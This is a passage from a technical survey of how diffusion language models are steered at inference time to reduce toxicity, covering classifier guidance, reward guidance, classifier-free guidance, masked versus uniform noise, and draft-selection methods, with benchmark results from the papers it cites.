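The approximation is inexact because a noisy draft could still become many different texts. Guidance should use the average of the classifier's probabilities for those texts. But a diffusion model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the texts themselves, and classifying that average generally gives a different probability. Suppose a draft could become either of two equally likely texts, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12 of being non-toxic. The correct probability for the draft is 0.55. If the classifier computes a logit as a weighted sum of its inputs, the two texts have logits of about 4 and −2. Their average has a logit of 1, or a probability of 0.73, so the approximation overstates the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic.

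The error is largest early in the process, when many texts are still possible and the prediction is a blend that may resemble none of them. *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023) found significant errors in methods that rely on this single prediction, and proposed averaging over several samples around it.

The Cornell group adopted that correction with 32 samples per step. The samples form a Gaussian cloud around the prediction, with a standard deviation of

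√((1 − ᾱ) / ᾱ)

where ᾱ rises from near 0 to 1 as writing proceeds. The deviation is 3 when ᾱ is 0.1 and about 0.33 when ᾱ is 0.9, so the cloud shrinks onto the prediction as the draft becomes clearer. The program scores all 32 points and combines them into one gradient:

−∇ log( (1/32) × Σ exp(ℓᵢ) )

Here ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss at point i, the negative log of the probability it assigns to the desired attribute. In this form, the points that the classifier rates as most toxic have the most influence. This adds negligible computation, because the diffusion model still runs once per step and only a very small classifier runs 32 times. However, the cloud only crudely approximates the real range of possible texts, since it spreads equally in every direction.

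### Steering a plan for the text

The Cornell system, described in *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* and abbreviated DGLM, applies guidance to the meaning of a continuation before any of its words exist. Given the opening of a text, it works as follows:

1. Sentence-T5, a publicly available encoder, converts the opening into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning and changes little when only the wording changes.
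2. A diffusion network starts from noise and, over 50 denoising steps, produces an embedding for a suitable continuation. This embedding is the plan.
3. At each of those steps, a toxicity classifier scores the predicted plan, and the program shifts the draft towards the non-toxic side.
4. A small network converts the finished plan into eight vectors, which an autoregressive model reads together with the opening as if they were extra tokens.
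5. The autoregressive model writes the continuation one token at a time.

The classifier is a logistic-regression probe, which has one weight for each number in the embedding:

p(non-toxic | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The gradient of log p, where p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the plan is non-toxic, is (1 − p) × w. It always points along w and shrinks as the plan improves, from 0.8w when p is 20% to 0.05w when p is 95%. Diffusion posterior sampling then backpropagates this gradient to the noisy draft.

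Adding a new requirement takes only labelled examples and a new probe. To combine requirements, the program adds the losses of several probes. The Cornell group demonstrated this with pairs such as negative sentiment and business news, but gave sample texts without success rates. Unlike Diffusion-LM's classifiers, which were tied to one language model, the probe reads Sentence-T5 embeddings, so it could in principle work with any system that plans in the same embedding space.

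The Cornell group first fine-tuned the autoregressive language model on 10 million web texts to write a continuation that matches a given embedding. An operator can swap probes freely in a finished DGLM system, but cannot apply the method to an arbitrary frozen model without this fine-tuning.

### Toxicity results

The group trained the toxicity probe on a public dataset from Jigsaw and tested the system on 5,000 neutral openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They generated 25 continuations of each opening and scored them with Perspective API. Because Perspective API changes over time, they re-scored the published outputs of the earlier methods with the current version.

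In the table below, maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all openings. The next column gives the share of openings with at least one continuation classified as toxic. Perplexity comes from the language model OLMo-1B, and the last column measures variety as the proportion of distinct three-token sequences.

| Method | Maximum toxicity | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
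|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.383 | 25.4% | 34.4 | 0.853 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.269 | 9.1% | 24.9 | 0.841 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 24.0% | 40.8 | 0.855 |
| GeDi | 0.243 | 5.1% | 170.5 | 0.827 |
| DExperts | 0.200 | 2.2% | 36.0 | 0.842 |
| DGLM, no guidance | 0.355 | 21.8% | 28.8 | 0.862 |
| DGLM, strength 5 | 0.182 | 2.5% | 30.7 | 0.865 |
| DGLM, strength 10 | 0.135 | 1.3% | 33.5 | 0.867 |
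| DGLM, strength 20 | 0.101 | 0.5% | 38.2 | 0.869 |

At a guidance strength of 10, DGLM did better on all four measures than DExperts, the best of the autoregressive plug-and-play methods. At a strength of 20, about 25 of the 5,000 openings led to a toxic continuation, compared with about 1,090 without guidance, while perplexity rose by a third. These results are much stronger evidence than the 2022 sentiment and syntax tests because they measure toxicity directly and compare DGLM with good baselines.

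The size of the improvement is less certain. Jigsaw supplied the probe's training data and runs the grader, Perspective API, so the probe and the grader may share some errors. The toxicity probe was also much less accurate than the sentiment probe. The openings were neutral, so the test did not cover openings that invite an insult. In that case the autoregressive model would receive a hostile opening and a polite plan, and its output could follow either.

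In the sentiment tests, lower perplexity may not have meant better text. At a guidance strength of 500, DGLM's text was 98.9% positive, and its perplexity fell from 35.6 without guidance to 25.0. But variety also fell, from 0.868 to 0.806, which suggests that the system was relying on stock phrases that are easy to predict.

### Speed, and whether the decoder follows the plan

DGLM makes its plan once, before it writes. The Cornell group compared its running time with that of plain GPT-2, using published figures for the other methods:

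| Method | Running time relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| GeDi | 2.9 |
| DExperts | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 270.1 |
| DGLM, 32 tokens | 7.4 |
| DGLM, 64 tokens | 4.4 |
| DGLM, 128 tokens | 2.6 |
| DGLM, 256 tokens | 1.7 |

These figures are consistent with a fixed planning time, about as long as GPT-2 takes to write 200 tokens. DGLM is therefore slower than DExperts for texts shorter than about 80 tokens and faster for longer ones. However, the group trained the autoregressive model on sequences of at most 96 tokens and ran its general quality tests on 32-token continuations, so the low overhead at 256 tokens applies to much longer texts than those tests covered. DGLM also represents the whole continuation, however long, as a single list of 768 numbers.

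The fluency in these results comes from the autoregressive half of the system. DGLM can revise its plan until the last denoising step, but it cannot change a word once it has generated it. Its success is therefore little evidence that a diffusion language model can repair harmful wording, though it does support the claim that steering the overall meaning in advance works better than adjusting each next token.

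Guiding the plan only helps if the decoder follows it, and the decoder follows it loosely. The Cornell group embedded the finished texts and measured their similarity to the plan on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical embeddings score 100. The default setting scored 58.5. When the group replaced the plan with pure noise, the score was still 36.7, because two continuations of the same opening tend to resemble each other. These figures are for unsteered plans, and the decoder may find it harder to follow a plan that guidance has pushed away from a likely continuation of the opening.

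Following the plan also raised perplexity, from 17.3 with a plan of pure noise to 30.1 at the default setting. Classifier-free guidance removed most of this increase by strengthening the opening's influence on the plan, lowering perplexity to 19.8.

The decoder follows the plan loosely, partly by design. The program adds a little noise to each finished plan to make the decoder less sensitive to small errors from the diffusion network, but this also makes it less sensitive to the safety signal. Sentence-T5's insensitivity to wording may also contribute, because an insult and a polite criticism can make nearly the same point.

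### A planner inside the language model

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called STAR-LDM. It uses a version of GPT-2 Large with two small added networks both to denoise the plan and to write the text. The model has 956 million parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text.

For control, they dropped diffusion posterior sampling and returned to a classifier trained on noisy input. This small network takes the noisy embedding and the current noise level as input. Its gradient applies directly to the draft, which avoids backpropagating through the language model that is now part of the denoiser. Each guided step therefore takes little compute, but training the classifier requires adding noise to the labelled examples.

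Early guidance is still unreliable even when the classifier is trained on noise. On held-out examples, the classifier's performance improved steadily as the noise level fell. Early drafts lack some information about the final text, and no classifier can recover it.

The toxicity test used 1,000 neutral openings with 10 continuations each. Charts from Lovelace and colleagues show much lower average toxicity for STAR-LDM than for DExperts at comparable perplexity. A guidance strength of 5 cut toxicity sharply while keeping variety close to that of the unguided model. Perplexity stopped improving after about 15 to 20 denoising steps of planning. With that many steps, STAR-LDM took about as long to write 96 tokens as GPT-2 XL, an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters.

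Both Cornell systems are very small by current standards, and neither can hold a conversation. Their results don't show whether the same control would work on a model that follows instructions.

### Reward guidance in TESS 2

Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *TESS 2*, applied the idea to a model that is about seven times larger and does follow instructions. They converted Mistral 7B, an autoregressive model, into a continuous diffusion model by training it on 45 billion more tokens, then fine-tuned it on about 326,000 examples of instructions and answers. TESS 2 represents tokens in the same almost-one-hot form as SSD-LM but refines the whole response at once, usually in 100 steps.

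Reward guidance follows SSD-LM's procedure but replaces the classifier with a reward model, a language model trained on human preferences to give each answer a single score. At each denoising step, the reward model scores the predicted text, and the program adds the gradient of that score, multiplied by the guidance strength, to the predicted logits. This skips the backward pass through the diffusion model but still needs a forward and a backward pass through the reward model, which has 7 billion parameters. As with SSD-LM, the guide and the diffusion model must share a tokenizer.

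Tae and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of answers to general requests. The unguided model scored 63.1, and a guidance strength of 0.25 raised this by 3 points. That closed about a fifth of the gap to an autoregressive Mistral model fine-tuned on the same instructions, which scored 77.1. Much higher strengths produced answers that were mostly dashes, yet the reward model scored them highly. The garbled reply in the first section showed the same failure, but here the guide's own gradient produced the nonsense.

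Tae and colleagues also found that the response was largely settled about 60% of the way through the denoising steps. Guidance therefore has most of its effect in the first part of the process, when the prediction is least reliable.

The experiment measured general helpfulness. Tae and colleagues did not test toxicity, and they expected TESS 2 to have the same problems with toxic and biased content as autoregressive models.

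### When the prediction is not a real word

In mid-2025, Yu and colleagues called TESS 2's use of an external reward model a unique approach. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to two masked models, Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B, and modified it. The paper also explains why early predictions mislead a reward model.

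A reward model is trained only on real tokens, but TESS 2's method gives it an average of token vectors at each position, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If hundreds of words are possible, that average may be far from all of their vectors. An earlier method, APS, avoids this by sampling one real token per position and scoring those tokens. But APS then applies the gradient as if it had been computed at the average, and the mismatch between the sampled tokens and the average grows with the diffusion model's uncertainty.

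The new method, EntRGi, blends the two inputs at each position:

input = (1 − w) × averaged vector + w × vector of one sampled token

The weight w is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by the largest possible entropy, which is about 11 for Dream. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 and w is 0.06, so the reward model's input is almost the pure average. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 6.9 and w is 0.63, so the sampled token gets most of the weight.

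Tejaswi and colleagues generated four answers per prompt and rated them from 1 to 5 with LMUnit, a separate judge. The table shows Dream's results on prompts from RewardBench 2, which covers safety, factual accuracy and following instructions.

| Method | Average reward | LMUnit score |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.38 | 4.15 |
| TESS 2's method | 2.23 | 4.22 |
| APS | 1.80 | 4.22 |
| EntRGi | 2.20 | 4.25 |

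All three forms of guidance clearly raised the reward, but the separate judge's scores rose by at most 0.10 points. On another prompt set, RM-Bench, EntRGi scored only 0.02 points higher than no guidance. The blend also did little better than TESS 2's simpler method in this setting. It helped more when the sampling was less random, scoring 4.22 against 4.12 for TESS 2's method and 3.74 without guidance.

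More guidance brought diminishing returns. The main tests used three gradient updates per denoising step, and generation ran at about half the speed of drawing four unguided answers. Tejaswi and colleagues report that the judge's scores collapsed beyond four updates, but their detailed results show a milder decline. Going from four updates to five lowered the score by about 0.1 points on RM-Bench and had no consistent effect on the other two prompt sets.

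They also relaxed the requirement for a shared tokenizer. LLaDA shares only about half of its vocabulary with the reward models they used, so they assigned a zero vector to every token without a match. Guidance still improved the reward, but it cannot act directly on the unmatched tokens. This could be a serious gap for a safety filter, since guidance would not directly steer the model away from any harmful words among them.

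One of the five LMUnit questions is whether the response is free of harmful, biased or inappropriate content, but Tejaswi and colleagues report only the average over all five. Reward guidance has therefore measurably improved general answer quality in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but the direct evidence on toxicity still comes from the two small Cornell systems.

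## Classifier guidance in masked diffusion models

EntRGi steers masked models by giving a reward model blends of word vectors, because computing a gradient requires an input that can change by small amounts. The methods below keep every position as either a mask or a real token. They use a classifier, or a second set of predictions from the language model itself, to change the probability of each token the model might fill in.

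### From gradients to token probabilities

Gradient guidance moves a draft slightly at each step, and a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. But a masked position goes from the mask to a word such as "kind" or "rude" in one jump.

Bayes' rule still applies, since it needs only probabilities. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, start from this guided step:

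p(z_s | z_t, y) ∝ p(y | z_s)^γ × p(z_s | z_t)

Here z_t is the current draft, z_s is the next one, y is the wanted attribute and γ is the guidance strength. The last factor is the frozen model's ordinary denoising step.

To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, a program has to divide it by its sum over all possible next drafts. Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* that continuous methods avoid this sum because it is the same for every next draft and so drops out of the gradient. The sum remains in masked diffusion, where it has about 10⁴⁴⁸ terms for a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and 100 positions.

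The sum is easy to compute for a single position. Suppose one word is missing and the model's candidates are "kind", "rude" and "idiotic". The program multiplies each word's probability by the word's non-toxic score raised to the power γ, then divides each product by the sum of all three.

| Word | Non-toxic score | Unguided | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.95 | 50% | 70% | 87% |
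| rude | 0.60 | 30% | 27% | 13% |
| idiotic | 0.10 | 20% | 3% | 0.04% |

Guidance almost eliminates the word with a very low score, but the borderline word keeps a substantial probability even at a strength of 3.

### Scoring one position at a time

Schiff and colleagues make guidance over the full sequence manageable by assuming that the guided choices at different positions are independent given the current draft. The classifier then only has to score drafts that differ from the current one in a single position. This approach adapts FUDGE, a method for autoregressive models.

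Guidance still takes a lot of computation because the classifier must score every vocabulary entry at every position. In the example of 100 positions and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, that is about three million scores per denoising step. The classifier must also be trained on partly masked text.

A first-order approximation removes most of the cost. A neural network classifier receives each token as a list of zeros with a single one, and the network can process values in between even though real text never contains them. A gradient therefore exists, and the program uses it to estimate the effect of a full jump:

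log p(y | draft with new token) ≈ log p(y | current draft) + g(new token) − g(mask)

The g values are the gradient's entries for the two tokens at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier compute the entries for all positions and tokens.

The estimate can be poor because replacing a mask with a word is not a small change. Suppose the classifier computes its logit as a weighted sum of its inputs and gives the draft with the mask still in place a score of 0.675, the average of the three words' scores weighted by the model's probabilities. The estimate is then 0.26 instead of 0.10 for "idiotic", and 1.39 for "kind", even though a probability cannot exceed 1. At a strength of 1, "idiotic" gets a probability of 5.6% instead of 3.0%.

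Nisonoff and colleagues reach a similar method without the independence assumption by treating denoising as a process in continuous time. Over an infinitely short interval, at most one position can change. The possible next drafts are therefore the current one and those that differ from it in one token, which is about three million in the example instead of 10⁴⁴⁸. The model supplies a rate for each change, meaning its probability per unit of time, and the classifier rescales it:

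guided rate = (p(y | new draft) / p(y | current draft))^γ × ordinary rate

A change that doubles the classifier's score happens twice as often as without guidance at γ = 1, and eight times as often at γ = 3. The rule is exact in continuous time, but a practical sampler takes finite steps and fills several positions in each, which reintroduces some of the error.

Nisonoff and colleagues compared exact guidance with the first-order approximation on molecules, DNA and proteins. Exact guidance did as well or better on molecules, and the two performed about equally well on DNA sequences of 500 letters. On proteins, exact guidance had the best or joint-best success rate for seven of eight targets, and the approximation did better on the eighth. They suspect that the classifier was miscalibrated for that target, in which case exact guidance follows the classifier's errors more closely. They left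 text to future work. DNA has an alphabet of four letters, so these results are weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words.

Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Guidance Matching*, argue that the first-order approximation is unsuitable for discrete data because its error can be large. They train a guidance network that takes the current draft and estimates, for every possible token at every position, how well finished outputs with that token there will match the target on average. The network makes all these estimates at once, so guidance needs only one pass through it per step. Each new target requires training a new network, which makes policy changes slower. Their tests covered simulations, text-to-image generation and multimodal understanding, but not toxicity.

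### Two harmless words that are hostile together

Scoring one position at a time has a weakness that greater guidance strength cannot fix. Suppose a reply contains "You should just" followed by two masks, and the model gives equal probability to two endings, "drop by" and "play dead". The first position is then 50% "drop" and 50% "play", and the second is 50% "by" and 50% "dead". If the program fills both positions in the same step, it chooses each word separately, so it writes "drop dead" a quarter of the time, even though the model gives that pair zero probability.

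The classifier misses this because it scores "drop" with the second word still masked and "dead" with the first word masked, and neither partial draft is hostile. If all four words score 0.95, guidance multiplies every option by the same number, and the hostile pair's probability stays at 25% at any guidance strength. A classifier that scored complete pairs, giving "drop dead" 0.05 and the others 0.95, would reduce that probability to under 2% at a strength of 1.

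*Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a toy dataset of 100 five-token sequences, where the model learns how common each token is at each position but not which tokens occur together. *Infinite Mask Diffusion for Few-Step Distillation* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch factorization error.

Taking more steps reduces the problem. If the program fills "drop" first, the model takes it as input in the next step and predicts "by". With the standard random-order sampler and equal steps, the chance that two particular positions are filled together is one divided by the number of steps, so the hostile pair appears in 2.5% of replies with 10 steps and 0.25% with 100. But these models are fast because they fill positions in parallel, so adding steps slows generation. Particle methods, which score and select among several whole drafts, are another way to avoid the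 assumption.

### CtrlDiff

*CtrlDiff* (Huang and Tang, 2025) tested classifier guidance of this kind on text. Its model writes in blocks, like DiffusionGemma, and uses masked diffusion within each block. A small network chooses the length of the next block and is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards low perplexity and longer blocks. The classifier reads the finished blocks and the draft of the current block, and treats positions within that block as independent.

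Working in blocks reduces the number of classifier scores, but the number is still large. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a block of 16 tokens requires 800,000 scores per step if the program evaluates every candidate token at each position.

Huang and Tang trained the classifier on Amazon reviews and guided continuations of 15 openings towards positive or negative sentiment. The table shows the effect of guidance strength. Accuracy comes from a pretrained sentiment classifier, variety is the proportion of distinct three-word sequences, and human raters scored fluency out of 5.

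| Guidance strength | Accuracy | Perplexity | Variety | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 30.6 | 0.98 | 4.51 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 35.2 | 0.97 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 88.6% | 43.9 | 0.90 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 56.7 | 0.81 | 3.89 |

Raising the guidance strength from 0.5 to 1 adds 26 points of accuracy and barely affects fluency. Raising it from 1 to 3 adds only six more points, while perplexity rises by 61% and the raters notice the decline in fluency.

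At a strength of 1, CtrlDiff did better than PPLM, which had 78.8% accuracy, a perplexity of 46.6 and a fluency score of 3.95. CTRL, an autoregressive model trained with control codes, was more accurate at 96.6%. The comparison leaves out GeDi and DExperts, which had far higher sentiment accuracy than PPLM in SSD-LM's tests, so it tests CtrlDiff against only a weak guided-decoding baseline.

One of the printed samples also illustrates that sentiment is a poor proxy for safety. Guided only towards a negative tone, like that of a bad review, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a list of massacres and torture. The sample's perplexity was only moderately higher than that of the unguided version.

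### Classifier-free guidance and steering away

The classifier-free form is much cheaper. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives it by applying Bayes' rule a second time, which replaces the classifier's score with a ratio of two predictions from the language model:

log p(guided) = γ × log p(token | draft, condition) + (1 − γ) × log p(token | draft) + constant

With γ = 1 this is ordinary conditional generation, and larger values amplify the condition's effect. Because the model predicts each position separately, the program can combine the conditional and unconditional predictions token by token and normalize them at each position. Each step takes two passes through the language model and no classifier calls. Filling several positions at once can still produce a phrase like "drop dead", because both predictions treat the positions as independent.

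Schiff and colleagues train one network to predict both with and without the condition by randomly hiding it during training. With a chat model such as LLaDA, the condition can be a prompt, so a new condition does not require retraining.

The same formula can steer away from a condition. The program gives the model a prompt that asks for the unwanted kind of text, then uses a negative weight:

p(guided) ∝ p(token | draft) × (p(token | draft) / p(token | draft, unwanted condition))^λ

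Suppose the model, when prompted for an insult, assigns 10% to "kind", 30% to "rude" and 60% to "idiotic", while its ordinary prediction remains 50%, 30% and 20%. At λ = 1 the guided probabilities are 87%, 10% and 2%. "Rude" falls even though its probability is the same under both prompts, because "kind" gains so much. The method depends on how well the model predicts the unwanted text, so a model that refuses to write insults would supply a useless comparison.

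### What guidance does to the distribution of outputs

In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) derived the effect of classifier-free guidance for texts of one and two tokens. They assumed a perfect model and infinitely small steps, so any distortion they found comes from guidance itself.

For a one-token sequence, guidance produces exactly the distribution that the formula specifies. This distribution favours outputs that occur only in the wanted class and suppresses outputs that the wanted class shares with others. Suppose the classes are harmless and harmful text, and a question about a lethal dose of medicine is equally likely to have come from either. At a guidance strength of 4, the question's probability relative to text found only in the harmless class is one eighth of its value at a strength of 1. As the strength grows, the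 probability of shared text approaches zero. This implies that strong guidance in a safety filter removes legitimate discussion of dangerous subjects along with harmful text.

With two tokens, the result no longer matches the formula, even under these ideal assumptions. Suppose a reply is equally likely to start with word A or word B. Word A leads with equal probability to a certainly polite reply, which scores 1, or a certainly toxic one, which scores 0. Word B always leads to a borderline reply that scores 0.5. Both words have an average score of 0.5, so guidance leaves them equally likely when the first word is chosen. Applying γ = 2 to the complete replies would instead give A a probability of two thirds, because the squared scores average 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Guidance therefore only approximates its target distribution, and raising γ does not simply strengthen the same control.

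### When to apply guidance

Strong guidance can also make a masked model fill in text too quickly. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (Rojas, Lai et al., 2025) traces this to the rate formula, which changes both how often a position is filled and which token fills it.

In the earlier example, the draft with the mask has a score of 0.675. Filling the mask with "kind" multiplies the score by 1.41, "rude" by 0.89 and "idiotic" by 0.15. At γ = 1, the average of these factors, weighted by the model's probabilities, is exactly 1, so the position fills at the scheduled rate. At γ = 3, the average of their cubes is 1.6, so the position fills 1.6 times as fast as scheduled. When half of such positions should still be masked, only 33% are, and at γ = 5 only 13% are. Tokens filled in too early are chosen with less context and are more likely to conflict with each other.

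The correction takes one line of code, which normalizes the guided token probabilities to sum to 1 and then applies the original filling rate. Rojas and colleagues tested it on text with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which wrote answers of up to 256 tokens to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. Accuracy was higher with the correction at every guidance strength. They used a simple sampler to isolate the effect. LLaDA's usual sampler fixes the number of tokens filled per step, which prevents this fault.

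Rojas and colleagues also analysed guidance that varies over time. In their two-token model, the output mostly reflects the guidance applied in the middle and at the end, while strong guidance at the start is harmful. Consistent with this, image quality in their ImageNet experiments improved when guidance increased over time and worsened when it decreased. They did not run this comparison on text.

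A later study of text points to the opposite conclusion. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) completed each partial draft from LLaDA-Instruct both with guidance left on and with it switched off, then compared how often the finished text met its requirement, such as containing given words or having a given structure. The test covered 13 subtasks with 200 prompts each.

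Every subtask had some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way. Where guidance helped, the benefit often came early. Some prompts had a clear point after which they no longer needed guidance. Switching it off at that point kept their success within a preset margin of full guidance on all 13 subtasks, even with many tokens still masked.

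Rojas and colleagues measured image quality, while Zhou and colleagues measured whether a text met a requirement, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Early guidance can determine what a text will be about and still make the writing worse. Zhou and colleagues did not test toxicity, but if it behaves like the requirements they did test, a safety signal has to act in the early steps, when a classifier has the least text to judge.

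Zhou and colleagues explain the variation between prompts with a simple relation. To a first approximation, one guided step changes the chance of eventual success by

guidance strength × covariance(guidance direction, chance of success from the next draft)

The covariance is positive when guidance favours tokens that make success more likely, zero when all likely tokens give the same chance of success, and negative when guidance favours tokens that make success less likely. A fixed guidance strength does not adjust for these differences.

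### Adjusting guidance to the draft

Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, published in November 2026, make the strength depend on the draft. They estimate the class posterior, the probability that the text will end up in a given class, from the predictions that classifier-free guidance already computes. After each step, the program updates it:

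new log posterior = old log posterior + log p(step | class) − log p(step)

Suppose the posterior for "insult" is 10%, and the program fills in "idiotic", which had a probability of 60% with the insult prompt and 20% without it. The prompt made the word three times as likely, so the posterior triples to 30%. Filling in "kind" instead would have lowered it to 2%. In practice, Koulischer and colleagues add two tuned constants that scale and shift each update.

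In a test on text, LLaDA-8B-Instruct generated sentences about a broad topic while the estimate tracked a narrower one. For sentences about beverages, the word "wine" raised the log posterior for the class "wine" by 2.3, multiplying the probability by about ten. "Cabernet" raised the log posterior by 1.3, and "syrup" lowered it by 5.5. An operator could therefore use the estimate to see which word pushed a text towards an unwanted class, information that an ordinary toxicity score for the finished text does not provide.

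The posterior also makes it possible to combine conditions with logical operators:

- **AND** asks for text that meets every condition. The program can add the log-probabilities under each condition, as discrete classifier-free guidance does, or add the rates. The two versions give different results.
- **OR** asks for text that meets at least one condition. It averages the rates, giving each condition a weight equal to its current posterior.
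- **NOT** avoids a class, using the rule below.

guided rate = R − p / (1 − p) × (R_class − R)

R is the ordinary rate, R_class is the rate under the unwanted condition, and p is the posterior of the unwanted class. The factor p / (1 − p) acts as a guidance strength that increases with the posterior. It is 0.11 when the posterior is 10%, 1 when it is 50%, and 9 when it is 90%. Guidance therefore barely changes a draft that shows no sign of the unwanted class.

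The clearest measurements concern antibody sequences, where the task was to exclude one gene family. A common family made up 27.8% of sequences generated without guidance, 1.3% with fixed negative guidance and 1.0% with the NOT operator. The same fixed strength was far too strong for a rare family. It almost eliminated the family but raised the distance between the generated sequences and the desired population from 0.007 without guidance to 0.326. NOT raised the distance only to 0.010, while reducing the family's share from 3.2% to 1.6%. NOT also balanced avoidance and quality better than fixed guidance on images of handwritten digits.

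On text, the NOT method performed only as well as telling the model in the prompt what to avoid. Koulischer and colleagues also acknowledge that the posterior changes only after a token appears. If the first sign of toxicity is a slur, the posterior rises only once the slur is in the draft. A standard masked model can't change that token, so the stronger guidance can affect only the words around it.

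### Masks or random tokens

For this reason, Schiff and colleagues argue that masking is the wrong kind of noise for guidance. Their alternative, UDLM, like DiffusionGemma, uses uniform noise, which replaces tokens with random tokens instead of masks. This gives guidance repeated chances to replace a bad token.

One experiment used classifier-free guidance to generate DNA sequences of 32,768 letters for a chosen species. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably a separate classifier recognized the intended species.

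| Guidance strength | Autoregressive | Masked (MDLM) | Uniform (UDLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Only the uniform model kept improving as guidance grew stronger, but its sequences became less realistic. A classifier trained to tell them from real DNA scored 0.52 (0.5 is chance) at a guidance strength of 1 and 0.87 at a strength of 3. On the masked model's sequences, it scored 0.93 at a strength of 3.

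The difference was larger for classifier guidance on molecules. When guided toward molecules with many rings, the masked model produced 113 valid molecules in 1,024 attempts, and the uniform model produced 897. Of these, 86 from the masked model and 432 from the uniform model were new, with nearly the same average number of rings. FUDGE, applied to an autoregressive model, produced 281 valid molecules, 104 of them new. On small images with classifier-free guidance, the masked model did better than the uniform model, with an FID of 15.6 compared with 23.2.

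None of these guidance experiments used text, where uniform noise performed worse than masking. On the One Billion Word benchmark, Schiff and colleagues measured a perplexity of 31.3 for UDLM, compared with 27.0 for the masked model and 22.3 for an autoregressive one. The gap almost vanished with small vocabularies, such as DNA or single characters. They attribute the gap to the far larger number of possible clean texts a model must account for when any visible token may be wrong. A classifier probably faces a similar difficulty, because a slur in an early draft may be random noise that the model is about to replace.

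Uniform noise, which replaces tokens with random ones, has since worked in DiffusionGemma, a large, fast language model. This makes it practical to test whether guidance against toxicity works better with uniform noise. So far, the evidence that uniform noise improves guidance comes from work on DNA and molecules.

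## Selecting among drafts and enforcing constraints

A classifier can control a diffusion language model without adjusting each token's probability. One approach is to generate several drafts at once and keep those the classifier scores best. Another is to set a limit on the classifier's score and correct the model's predictions until the text meets it. Both approaches evaluate complete drafts, so they can catch a phrase like "drop dead", which a classifier that scores one position at a time misses.

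### Best-of-n

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n, which generates n finished texts independently, scores each one with a classifier and returns the best. Because the classifier scores only finished text, an ordinary text classifier is sufficient, and the method works just as well with autoregressive models.

*ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026) used best-of-n as a baseline for reducing toxicity in LLaDA. The model generated 40-token continuations of the 791 most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts. Without selection, 40.9% of the continuations were toxic. Choosing the better of two drafts reduced this to 24.9%, and choosing the best of four reduced it to 13.2%. If every draft had the same independent 40.9% chance of being toxic, and the grading classifier also did the choosing, the rates would have been 16.7% and 2.8%. The actual rates were probably higher because some openings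 almost always lead to a toxic continuation, and extra drafts help least with those.

Best-of-n is inefficient when the desired attribute is rare. If one draft in 300 has it, a batch of eight has only a 2.6% chance of including such a draft. The program also completes every draft, even those that look unpromising early on.

### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, introduced a method that compares drafts while they are still incomplete. Feynman-Kac steering, named after a family of mathematical models used to simulate rare events, aims for this distribution:

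p(text) × exp(γ × r(text))

Here r is the reward, a score for the finished text, and γ is the guidance strength. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, this is the rule from the first section, p(text) × p(attribute | text)^γ. The program works as follows:

1. It starts k drafts and advances each by a few denoising steps.
2. It estimates the reward that each draft will earn when finished.
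3. It gives each draft the weight exp(γ × (new estimate − previous estimate)).
4. It draws k drafts from this set, with probability proportional to weight. It can draw the same draft more than once, so good drafts multiply and bad ones tend to disappear.
5. The surviving drafts continue independently, and copies of the same draft diverge as the model fills in different words.

Multiplying the weights from all rounds cancels the intermediate estimates, leaving only the final reward and a constant shared by all drafts. With enough drafts, the output therefore follows the intended distribution even if the intermediate estimates are poor, though it then takes more drafts.

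Suppose four drafts start fully masked, so each has an estimated 0.50 probability of ending up non-toxic. After the first few steps, the estimates differ. The reward is the log of this probability and γ is 1, so each draft's weight is its new probability divided by 0.50.

| Draft | New estimate | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.8 | 45% | 1.8 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.2 | 30% | 1.2 |
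| C | 0.40 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2 |

A typical result is two copies of A and one each of B and C. If D contained "drop dead", a standard masked sampler could not have changed those words after committing them. Selection removes them by discarding the whole draft, which works only if at least one of the other drafts doesn't contain the phrase.

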